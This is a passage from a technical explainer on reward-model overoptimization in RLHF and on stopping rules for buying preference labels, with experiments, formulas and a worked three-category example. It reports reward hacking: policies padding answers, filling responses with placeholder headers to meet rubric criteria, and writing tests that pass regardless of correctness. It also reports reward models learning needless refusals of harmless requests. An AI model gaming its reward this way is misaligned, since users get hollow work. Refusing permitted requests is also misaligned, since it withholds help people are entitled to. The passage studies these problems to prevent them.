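**The labels.** $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those earns $\mu$ on average. If a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the model can at best find the top one among about $2pM$. The expected maximum of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, which leads to

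$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$$

Both limits apply at once, so the gain cannot exceed the smaller one. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset whose gain comes within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the limit when $K$ and $pM$ are large. The limit holds for every way of using the labels, so an ordinary reward model may do worse.

If the number of labels $M$ is what limits the gain and every response is relevant, doubling $M$ from 10,000 raises the achievable gain by 3.7%, since $\sqrt{\log 20{,}000 / \log 10{,}000} = 1.037$. Doubling it from 100,000 raises the gain by 3.0%. At 50 cents a label, the first doubling costs $5,000 and the second $50,000. To achieve a gain 10% larger than 10,000 labels allow, a developer would need about 69,000 labels.

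Additional labels help more when each one bears on only a few prompts, because there is more left to learn. If only one response in 100 is relevant, doubling the number of labels adds 7.3% at 10,000 labels and 4.9% at 100,000. Either way, returns shrink steadily, and the formula has no sharp stopping point.

The team tested this formula in the experiment described earlier, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy without label noise, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The pattern held when the team replaced best-of-n with an idealised form of reinforcement learning. It also held with 33.6% of the labels flipped, though the fit was looser, at about 95–96% for the two smaller proxies.

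These flips were milder than you might expect from the figure. The team sampled noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which most often flips labels on pairs of similar quality, where choosing the wrong response matters least. A shared preference for longer responses would also flip labels on pairs with large differences in quality, and always in favor of the longer response.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of more labels from the effect of more prompts, because each prompt came with 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Collecting more labels on the same prompts might therefore add less than the curve predicts. The curve's exact shape is uncertain too. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, a plain logarithm fitted slightly better than the square-root form, and under that formula every doubling of the number of labels adds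 the same amount.

### Getting more from the labels already collected

A fall in the gold reward doesn't always call for more labels. Sometimes the reward model is making random errors that a better use of the same data can avoid. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with 25% of the labels wrong. They trained five reward models on the same data, each with a different random seed, and combined their scores in three ways:

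| Score used for selection | Best-of-n with 25% wrong labels |
|---|---|
| The average of the five | Gold reward still fell after its peak |
| The lowest of the five | No fall |
| The average minus a penalty for disagreement | No fall |

Averaging fails because one model that scores a poor response far too high can still make it rank first. Taking the lowest score prevents this as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response. All three methods ended with higher gold rewards than a single reward model, by up to about 75%.

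Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two cautious methods reduced the fall but prevented it only with a small penalty on divergence. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large and lost much of its performance as a result. The benefits of ensembles and more data added together, so ensembles are worth trying before the developer buys another batch.

An ensemble can also help explain a fall. If the cautious methods remove it, random differences between the reward models were probably the main cause. But all five models were trained on the same labels, so if annotators favour length, all five will give padded answers high scores, and the penalty for disagreement won't lower those scores.

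The problem remains when written criteria replace preference labels. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines rubric rewards, where an AI judge checks each response against a list of criteria and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A weaker judge supplied the training reward, and a stronger one graded the model every 20 steps on a separate benchmark. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Late in the science runs, responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content.

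The stronger judge can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in that judge would shift the whole curve without bending it downwards. A bias that grows as the responses change could bend it, so they also looked at which criteria the weaker judge had wrongly credited and how the responses had changed.

Their remedy was to ignore a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick raised the reward every time. Dropping half the criteria raised the largest model's science score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%, but raised its peak score only from 67.5% to 69.8%. The peak on medical questions rose only from 31.2% to 31.5%. The method mostly protected gains that the model had already made. A developer testing new labels should therefore compare peak scores, because a smaller drop after the peak may only mean that the reward has become harder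 to exploit.

### Does a fresh batch move the peak?

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) provide the most direct evidence on fresh labels in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four training rounds, a gold model labelled new responses from the latest language model, and the researchers trained a new reward model and optimized against it. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed above that level and was higher than in the first round at the same divergence. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained.

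Both the number of labels and how recent they were mattered. Reward models trained on labels from all rounds did best, but those trained only on the latest batch, which was no larger than the first, also avoided the collapse. A label on the model's current output can therefore be more useful than another label on its output from before training.

Gao and colleagues had predicted shrinking returns of this kind. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, splitting a given distance $d$ into $k$ rounds with fresh labels adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold reward. With four rounds, the second contributes 50% of this gain, the third 29% and the fourth 21%.

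A developer can use the same idea to test a batch of labels:

1. Collect labels on pairs that the current language model wrote.
2. Train one reward model on the old labels and another on the old and new labels together, with several random seeds each.
3. Have the same starting model write 1,024 responses to each of 1,200 prompts. Let both reward models pick their favourites from the first 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024.
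4. On half of the prompts, have careful annotators who supplied none of the training labels compare each pick with a fixed reference response. This locates the peak for each reward model.
5. On the other half, have them compare the two reward models' picks at their peaks directly.

Splitting the prompts matters because the highest of five noisy measurements is likely to be too high. Both reward models should also select from the same starting model. Wolf and colleagues found that an overoptimized language model often couldn't recover, so starting from one could hide the benefit of good labels.

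| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The new peak is higher | The fresh labels added information about the gold standard |
| Accuracy on new labels rises, but the peak stays put | The labels are redundant, or follow habits that the gold standard doesn't reward |
| The peak is the same, but the fall is gentler | The reward model is harder to exploit, but its best picks are no better |
| The new peak is lower | The fresh labels may be misdirected |

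If the peak is at 1,024 responses for both reward models, neither has reached its limit, and the developer needs a larger pool or reinforcement learning to find the limits.

The test can detect only large effects. With 600 direct comparisons, the standard error is about two percentage points, so the new reward model has to win about 54% of them to be distinguishable from chance. Under Aouad and colleagues' upper limit, doubling 10,000 labels raises the achievable gain by 0.16 standard deviations of gold reward. If one standard deviation equals one point on the Bradley-Terry scale, that gain corresponds to a 54% win rate. Adding 1,000 labels would give 50.6%, which this test could not distinguish from no effect. An unchanged peak after a small batch is therefore weak evidence that labels have stopped helping. The developer can get a better estimate by also training reward models on a quarter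 and a half of the old labels and checking how far the peak moved with each doubling.

### Errors in the gold standard

A synthetic gold model makes these experiments affordable, but it cannot reveal biases that people share. Gao and colleagues' gold model was trained on labels from InstructGPT's annotators. If those annotators rewarded needless hedging, the gold model probably does too, and a proxy that learns to hedge will appear to improve. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want.

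In the earlier example of a shared bias, at most 80% of the proxy gain could be real, however many labels were collected. If the gold model had the same bias, the measured share would approach 100%. The peak would keep rising with every batch, and the developer would conclude that the labels were still adding information about intent, even though part of the improvement came from learning the bias more precisely.

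The gold model's judgement is doubtful even on the question about the sponge. Out of 30,000 responses, the proxy selected an answer about potholes and the damage they do to vehicles. The gold model scored that answer 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave "A sponge".

Human judges can share the annotators' biases too, so the peak test should include some of the product's users and people from outside the original group of annotators, with time to check facts. They should look at picks from the largest pools as well as those near the peak, because strong optimization exaggerates whatever the reward model favours, and judges may object to a flaw they would overlook in a milder form. For example, Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimized models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

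## Deciding when to stop

To decide whether to buy another batch of labels, a developer has to estimate how much information the next label would add and compare that with its price. Researchers in robotics have built a stopping rule on expected information gain. Rules that need less computation only check whether the reward model's predictions have stopped changing. All these rules can fail when the labels or the model are biased, so the developer needs to combine them with the earlier checks.

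### Estimating what the next label would add

Expected information gain is how much the next label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward model, in bits. One way to estimate it is to train an ensemble of $K$ reward models that fit the existing labels about equally well. For a new pair, member $k$ predicts that the annotator will choose the first response with probability $p_k$. With $H$ as the entropy used earlier, the expected gain is

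$$G = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about which response the annotator will choose. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which member was right. A label can resolve only the difference between them.

If every member predicts 50% for a pair of forgettable birthday poems, the average prediction is also 50%. The average and each member's prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is $1 - 1 = 0$. All members predict that the annotator will choose at random, so neither choice would favour one member over another.

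For two answers to a programming question, half the members might predict a 90% chance that the annotator prefers the first answer, while the other half predict 10%. The average is again 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each member's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The gain is 0.53 bits, because either choice by the annotator is strong evidence against half of the ensemble.

A developer who looked only at the average prediction would treat the two pairs as equally worth labelling. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found this flaw in a popular method for choosing a robot's questions to its user. The method favoured questions whose answers were hard to predict, and they proved that, under its formula, no question could score higher than one with two identical options. In less extreme cases it produced questions such as whether a robot arm should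 move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. In tests with 15 people in simulations and 12 with a real robot, participants found the questions chosen by information gain easier to answer.

### Weighing information against cost

Bıyık and colleagues turned this calculation into a stopping rule. Their method assigns each question $Q$ a cost $c(Q)$, finds the question that maximizes $G(Q) - c(Q)$, and stops if that maximum is negative, meaning that every remaining question's cost exceeds the value of its answer.

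The theorem states that it is best to stop once no single question is worth its cost, provided that four conditions hold. The model of how people choose has to be right, and each answer has to be independent of the earlier ones given the person's preferences. A question's cost can depend only on the question, and the search has to find the best question available. Under these conditions, the answers to a list of questions give no more information together than the sum of what each would give alone, so if no single question is worth its cost now, no list of questions is either.

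That argument works for a list of questions fixed in advance, but a developer who chooses the second question after seeing the first answer can sometimes do better. Suppose a user is equally likely to be a beginner or an expert, and equally likely to want worked examples or not. One question identifies the user's level with 89% reliability, which provides 0.5 bits of information. Asking the user to choose between two beginners' tutorials reveals whether a beginner wants examples, but experts choose at random. Asking them to choose between two technical notes reveals whether an expert wants examples, but beginners choose at random. When the user's level is unknown, each of these comparisons also provides 0.5 bits.

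If a question must yield more than 0.6 bits to be worth asking, the rule stops immediately. But asking about the user's level and then showing the matching pair yields $0.5 + 0.89 = 1.39$ bits, which is more than the 1.2 bits required for two questions. The journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), acknowledges that information gain lacks the mathematical property that would rule out such cases, but it keeps the theorem. A developer should therefore also estimate the value of a short plan, such as a pilot batch followed by a targeted one, before concluding that no question is worth asking.

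The rule also needs bits and costs to be on the same scale. To set that scale, Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 users and found the point where learning levelled off for each one, meaning that three successive estimates of the user's preferences were about equally accurate. They calculated the cost that would make the rule stop at that point for each user, then tested the average cost on 100 new simulated users. The rule stopped close to the best point, but the cost reflected when learning levelled off, not anyone's time or money. Setting it also required simulated users, whose true preferences the researchers knew.

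*Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* (Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn, 2007) compares the cost of more labels with the expected improvement in performance, instead of measuring information in bits. This also avoids paying for information that makes no practical difference, such as a precise estimate of a minor preference about punctuation.

Their idea is easy to apply to a learning curve. If each doubling of the data adds $g$ points of accuracy, one more label on top of $N$ adds about $g/(N \ln 2)$ points. If a point is worth $V$ dollars and a label costs $c$, the next label stops paying for itself at

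$$N^* = \frac{g\,V}{c\,\ln 2}$$

If each doubling of the number of labels adds 1.1 points, as in OpenAI's summarization study, a point is worth $10,000, and a label costs 50 cents, then the stopping point is about 32,000 labels. Liu and colleagues at Skywork estimate that each of their labelled pairs cost between $0.10 and $0.70. Over that range, the stopping point falls from about 159,000 labels to 23,000. The value of a point is harder to estimate, but choosing a figure before seeing the next result makes it harder to justify one more batch afterwards.

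### Two cheaper rules

*A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions* (Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker, 2009) proposes stopping when new labels no longer change the model's predictions much. Each new version of the model classifies the same 2,000 set-aside examples, which need no labels. Labeling stops when agreement between successive versions, measured by kappa, averages at least 0.99 over the last three comparisons.

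In tests on 11 tasks, such as filtering spam and recognising the names of proteins, the rule stopped after an average of 2,152 labels, compared with 28,509 in the full datasets. The average F-measure, which combines the share of relevant items a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct, was 81.7 with the rule and 81.3 with all the labels. On the three tasks that involved biological names, stopping early lowered the F-measure by between 0.8 and 1.9 points. In one spam dataset, lowering the rule's threshold from 0.99 to 0.97 reduced the number of labels by about 100, but the F-measure fell from 94.6 to 90.9.

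The rule needs adjusting for reward models. Adding 200 labels to 40,000 will hardly change a model even if the next 40,000 would change it a lot, so the developer should compare versions whose training data differ by a fixed proportion, such as a quarter. Neural networks also vary with the random seed, so a sensible threshold is the agreement between two reward models trained on the same labels with different seeds. Once adding a quarter more labels changes the predictions no more than changing the seed does, the extra labels have no visible effect.

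A developer can also test split-half reliability by dividing the labels into two random halves, analysing each separately and comparing the results. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this test in a study of advertisements inside chatbot answers. Twelve annotators compared versions of an answer with the advertisement placed before it, early in it, late in it or after it. The study collected 18,576 judgements across 258 conversations, with the advertisement marked as sponsored in half of the judgements.

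The team split the conversations in half 100 times, estimated how much people liked each position in each half, and correlated the two sets of estimates. Each half has only half the data, so they corrected the correlation $\rho$ to the value expected for the full dataset:

$$\rho_{\text{full}} = \frac{2\rho}{1+\rho}$$

Reliability for overall preference was 0.975 when the advertisement was marked and 0.966 when it wasn't. More labels of the same kind would therefore barely change the average ranking of the four positions.

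Annotators in Ai and colleagues' study could choose either version or a tie. The best model, trained on the human labels, correctly predicted only 50.5% of individual judgements with marked advertisements and 55.8% with unmarked ones. The labels were enough to establish where people like advertisements on average, but not to predict reliably which version an annotator would prefer in a particular conversation. Ai and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a ceiling on performance. Each comparison had only one annotator, so the data can't show how much of the remaining error a better model could remove.

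The test also depends on how the developer splits the labels. Ai and colleagues split by conversation, so the same 12 people supplied labels to both halves, and any habit they shared would appear in both. Splitting by annotator would show whether the result carries over to other people from the same pool. Neither split shows whether the result holds under different conditions. Annotators liked the advertisement best late in the answer when it had no sponsorship mark, but at the end when it had one, so collecting more labels under one condition would not have revealed the preference under the other.

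To apply the test to a reward model, the developer can train one model on each half of the data and correlate the two models' score gaps on new pairs. If random error shrinks in proportion to the number of labels, a correlation of 0.80 between the halves implies 0.89 for the full dataset and 0.94 for a dataset twice as large. If the halves correlate at 0.97, the same calculation gives 0.985 and 0.992, so doubling the data would hardly change the scores.

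Neither rule needs extra labels, so both are useful for deciding when to run more expensive checks. It is hard to know in advance which rule will work best. In *Hitting the Target*, Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues (2021) ran a large comparison of stopping rules using a cost measure that trades accuracy against labels. They point out that anyone comparing the rules on their own project would have to buy the extra labels they were trying to avoid.

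### How the rules stop at the wrong time

Expected information gain measures disagreement within the ensemble, so it is close to zero when all the members make the same mistake. If every member has learned the annotators' preference for long answers, the expected gain is almost zero for a pair with a padded answer, even though a careful annotator would contradict them all. Checking whether predictions are stable or whether two halves of the data match has the same weakness, because a bias that runs through the whole dataset is stable and appears in both halves.

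A reward model can also be unable to represent what is left to learn. Suppose half the annotators always prefer rhyming poems and half always prefer free verse. If the models in the ensemble don't take the annotator's identity as input, they will all correctly predict 50% for each pair, so the estimated gain from another label is zero. For a model that does take it as input, the first label from a new annotator provides a full bit of information, because it reveals which group that person belongs to.

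The ensemble's uncertainty is an approximation. Bıyık and colleagues assumed that a reward was a weighted sum of a few known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. This made it practical to sample the possible weights. A language model's reward model has billions of weights, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes measuring uncertainty in large networks as a key challenge. Its method tracks uncertainty along a few directions in which the weights can vary. The method predicted preferences at least as well as four common alternatives and ran much faster, but the tests used simulated control tasks, not language.

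*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of measuring uncertainty in reward models for language. Model size and the model that training started from mattered most, and the paper concludes that most earlier work could have benefited from different design choices. One measure that is particularly useful here counts the pairs on which a reward model is confidently wrong, meaning that it ranks the worse response higher and the plausible ranges of the two scores don't overlap. A developer can count these pairs on the consensus set before trusting a low estimate of information gain. Single labels are less suitable because a correct and confident prediction looks wrong whenever the annotator made a mistake.

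Errors in the estimates can also keep a project going too long. The stopping rule depends on the best remaining question, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose 100,000 unlabelled pairs are each worth 0.02 bits, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 bits. The highest estimate will be around 0.11 bits, so a developer with a threshold of 0.05 would keep buying labels that aren't worth their cost. Re-estimating the gain for the top pairs with a second ensemble, trained with different seeds, removes much of this error.

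### A worked example with three kinds of prompt

Imagine a company training an assistant has bought 40,000 labels for each of three kinds of prompt: coding help, creative writing, and requests that the assistant might refuse. It plans to buy another 40,000 of each at 50 cents a label, for a total of $60,000.

Before it does, it has four people label 300 pairs of each kind twice, which costs $3,600. It also builds a consensus set of 400 pairs for each kind of prompt, with three careful annotators per pair at $5 a label, for $18,000. These annotators don't see the company's guidelines. The results are as follows, with accuracy given for reward models trained on 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 labels:

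| | Coding help | Creative writing | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 76% | 60% | 84% |
| Self-agreement | 78% | 80% | 90% |
| Ceiling range | 76–86% | 60–72% | 84–91% |
| Accuracy on single labels | 67%, 70%, 73% | 62%, 62%, 62% | 85%, 86%, 86% |
| Accuracy on the consensus set | 74%, 78%, 82% | 66%, 66%, 67% | 74%, 71%, 68% |
| Share of the reward model's improvement over guessing that style alone provides | 10% | 20% | 90% |
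| Correlation between halves | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Average information gain per label | 0.09 bits | 0.01 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Verdict | Continue | Stop pooling and personalize | Stop and rewrite the instructions |

The refusal labels look like the best data at first, because annotators agree most often, the reward model predicts their choices most accurately, and the two halves of the data give nearly the same scores. Expected information gain is 0.01 bits for both the refusal and the creative writing labels. It would rightly lead the company to stop buying both, but it can't show that they need different remedies.

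The company should check the table for shared bias first, because shared bias looks like information on every other measure. Next it should check whether stable differences between people explain the disagreement, because a pooled learning curve can't show what a personalized model would learn. It should weigh further improvement against the price of more feedback only after these two checks.

**Refusals.** Accuracy on the consensus set falls from 74% to 68% as the training data grow, while accuracy on single labels stays high. The drop is about 3.5 times its standard error if the smallest and largest models disagree on 12% of the pairs. The style regression suggests that refusals and warnings are the cause, since their presence in a response accounts for 90% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. A strong effect isn't suspicious by itself in this slice, because a refusal is part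 of the content. The company therefore tests annotators on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. They choose the refusal 35% of the time, although their agreement on the same pairs implies a flip rate of only 9%.

The annotators have been following guidelines to prefer "the safer response" whenever a request mentions violence, drugs or crime, so another 40,000 labels would reinforce the same mistake. The company should rewrite the guidelines to ask how likely real harm is, then run a pilot on a few hundred pairs. If annotators still choose the refusal on about a third of the harmless requests, the guidelines weren't the main problem. If that rate falls sharply, the company can begin a new batch. It should also relabel or drop the old pairs in which only one response refused, since mixing them with the new labels would reintroduce the old rule.

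**Creative writing.** Annotators agree with themselves 80% of the time but with each other only 60% of the time, so stable differences between them account for half of their disagreement. They could be reading the task differently, so the company gives half of them a definition of good creative writing with examples. Agreement within that group rises only to 61%. Individual annotators' habits also appear in both halves of their labels. Some choose the longer piece 75% of the time and others 30%, but the pooled style result hides this because the two habits largely cancel out.

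The reward model's accuracy rises from 62% to 70% when the company includes each judge's identity in its input. More labels would therefore add little information if they are pooled, but they would still add information if each is linked to the person who gave it. The same $20,000 could pay for 400 of the product's users to judge 100 pairs each. If the product can't adapt to individuals, the company should stop buying these labels and choose a default that most users find acceptable.

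For coding help, annotators agree with each other about as often as they agree with themselves, so there is little sign of stable differences in taste. Style explains little of the reward model's success. On programs that the company can run, annotators choose the wrong program 14% of the time, which matches the rate of flipped labels implied by their agreement. The labels are noisy, but nothing suggests that they are systematically wrong, and both learning curves are still rising.

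Each doubling has added four points on the consensus set. If a point is worth $10,000, the earlier formula puts the stopping point at about 115,000 labels. The next 40,000 labels should therefore be worth buying, since they would cost about $5,000 a point if the trend continues. The doubling after that would cost $40,000 and would have to add at least four points to break even. The company should measure the curve again at 80,000 labels instead of relying on a line drawn through three measurements.

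The checks cost $21,600 and redirect $40,000 of planned spending. They would make no sense for a project with a budget of $5,000. A smaller team could start with 100 repeated pairs and 100 consensus pairs per kind of prompt. This would probably reveal a gap as large as the one in creative writing, but could easily miss a six-point fall like the one in refusals.

### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

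Instead of buying another full batch or stopping, a developer can have a language model label most pairs and pay people to check the rest. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first train a reward model on GPT-4o's labels for all the pairs. They then rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports GPT-4o's label, and keep the strongly supported labels. They automatically reverse the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, and have people judge doubtful pairs ranked next to those. They then retrain the reward model on the improved labels, counting each human label four times, and repeat the process.

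On HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels alone to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the pairs. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7% of the pairs. Language models trained on the resulting labels beat those trained on a full set of human labels. Using the same number of human labels on random pairs helped much less.

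These savings are probably overstated, because Xu and colleagues altered the "human" labels. They first trained a reward model on the original labels, then reversed every label that didn't match the model's prediction, which was 25% of them in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summaries. They treated the resulting labels as the correct answers throughout, so their simulated annotator always matched a reward model's predictions, which made it much easier to imitate than a person. Their reason was that both datasets contain many mistakes, and language models trained on the altered labels did perform better. But the experiment doesn't show that 6% of real human labels would be as useful as the full set.

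Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, give nearly the opposite advice. They recommend training on pairs with large score gaps and dropping pairs with small gaps, because single labels on close pairs are unreliable. If between 30% and 70% of people would choose the first response, measuring that share to within ten percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels, depending on the share and the confidence required. They also had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF 12 times each, and its choices were more consistent on pairs with larger gaps.

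The two recommendations fit different kinds of doubt. If the language model lacked the knowledge to judge a pair, one label from a person who has that knowledge can resolve the doubt. If people are split or indifferent, one more label is close to random. The developer can find out which kind of doubt is more common by having four people judge each of 100 doubtful pairs. If they mostly agree, sending such pairs to people is worthwhile.

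In the worked example, this approach would suit coding help. A language model could label the next 40,000 pairs, and experts could judge 7% of them at $5 each, for $14,000 instead of $20,000. The approach would be risky for refusals. If the language model's labels consistently favour needless caution, the reward model will learn the same bias, and those pairs will never look doubtful enough to be sent to a person. Xu and colleagues have people check fewer than 0.1% of the pairs from the strongly supported group, to catch a serious mismatch at the start. Checking a larger random sample in every round would be more likely to reveal subtler problems.

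### When labels become informative again

A decision to stop collecting feedback applies only to the responses the language model was writing at the time. The stopping theorem assumes a fixed pool of questions, but training changes the pool. Pairs of responses that seemed redundant before training may give no guidance about what the model writes afterwards.

Suppose the coding assistant starts adding tests to its programs because annotators preferred the few tested programs in the original data. Some of the new tests check the program properly, and others pass no matter what the program does. Annotators have never compared the two kinds, so members of the ensemble may disagree about them. The average information gain could be 0.01 bits on the old pairs and 0.2 bits on the new ones, so labels would be worth buying again.

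After each round of training, the developer can have the ensemble score a few thousand pairs from the new model, which takes computing time but no new labels. A rise in expected information gain is a reason to resume collecting feedback. The absence of a rise is weaker evidence for stopping, because every member of the ensemble might wrongly reward the useless tests. Careful annotators should therefore also judge about 300 randomly chosen new pairs. A drop in the reward model's accuracy on careful judgements from 82% before training to 70% on the new pairs would be more than three times its standard error.

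Such a drop shows that the reward model is out of date, but new pairs can also be harder because their responses are closer in quality. Before buying a large batch, the developer can label a small one and check whether adding it raises the best result optimization can reach. These restarts may also become less useful over time, as rounds of fresh labels did for Wolf and colleagues.
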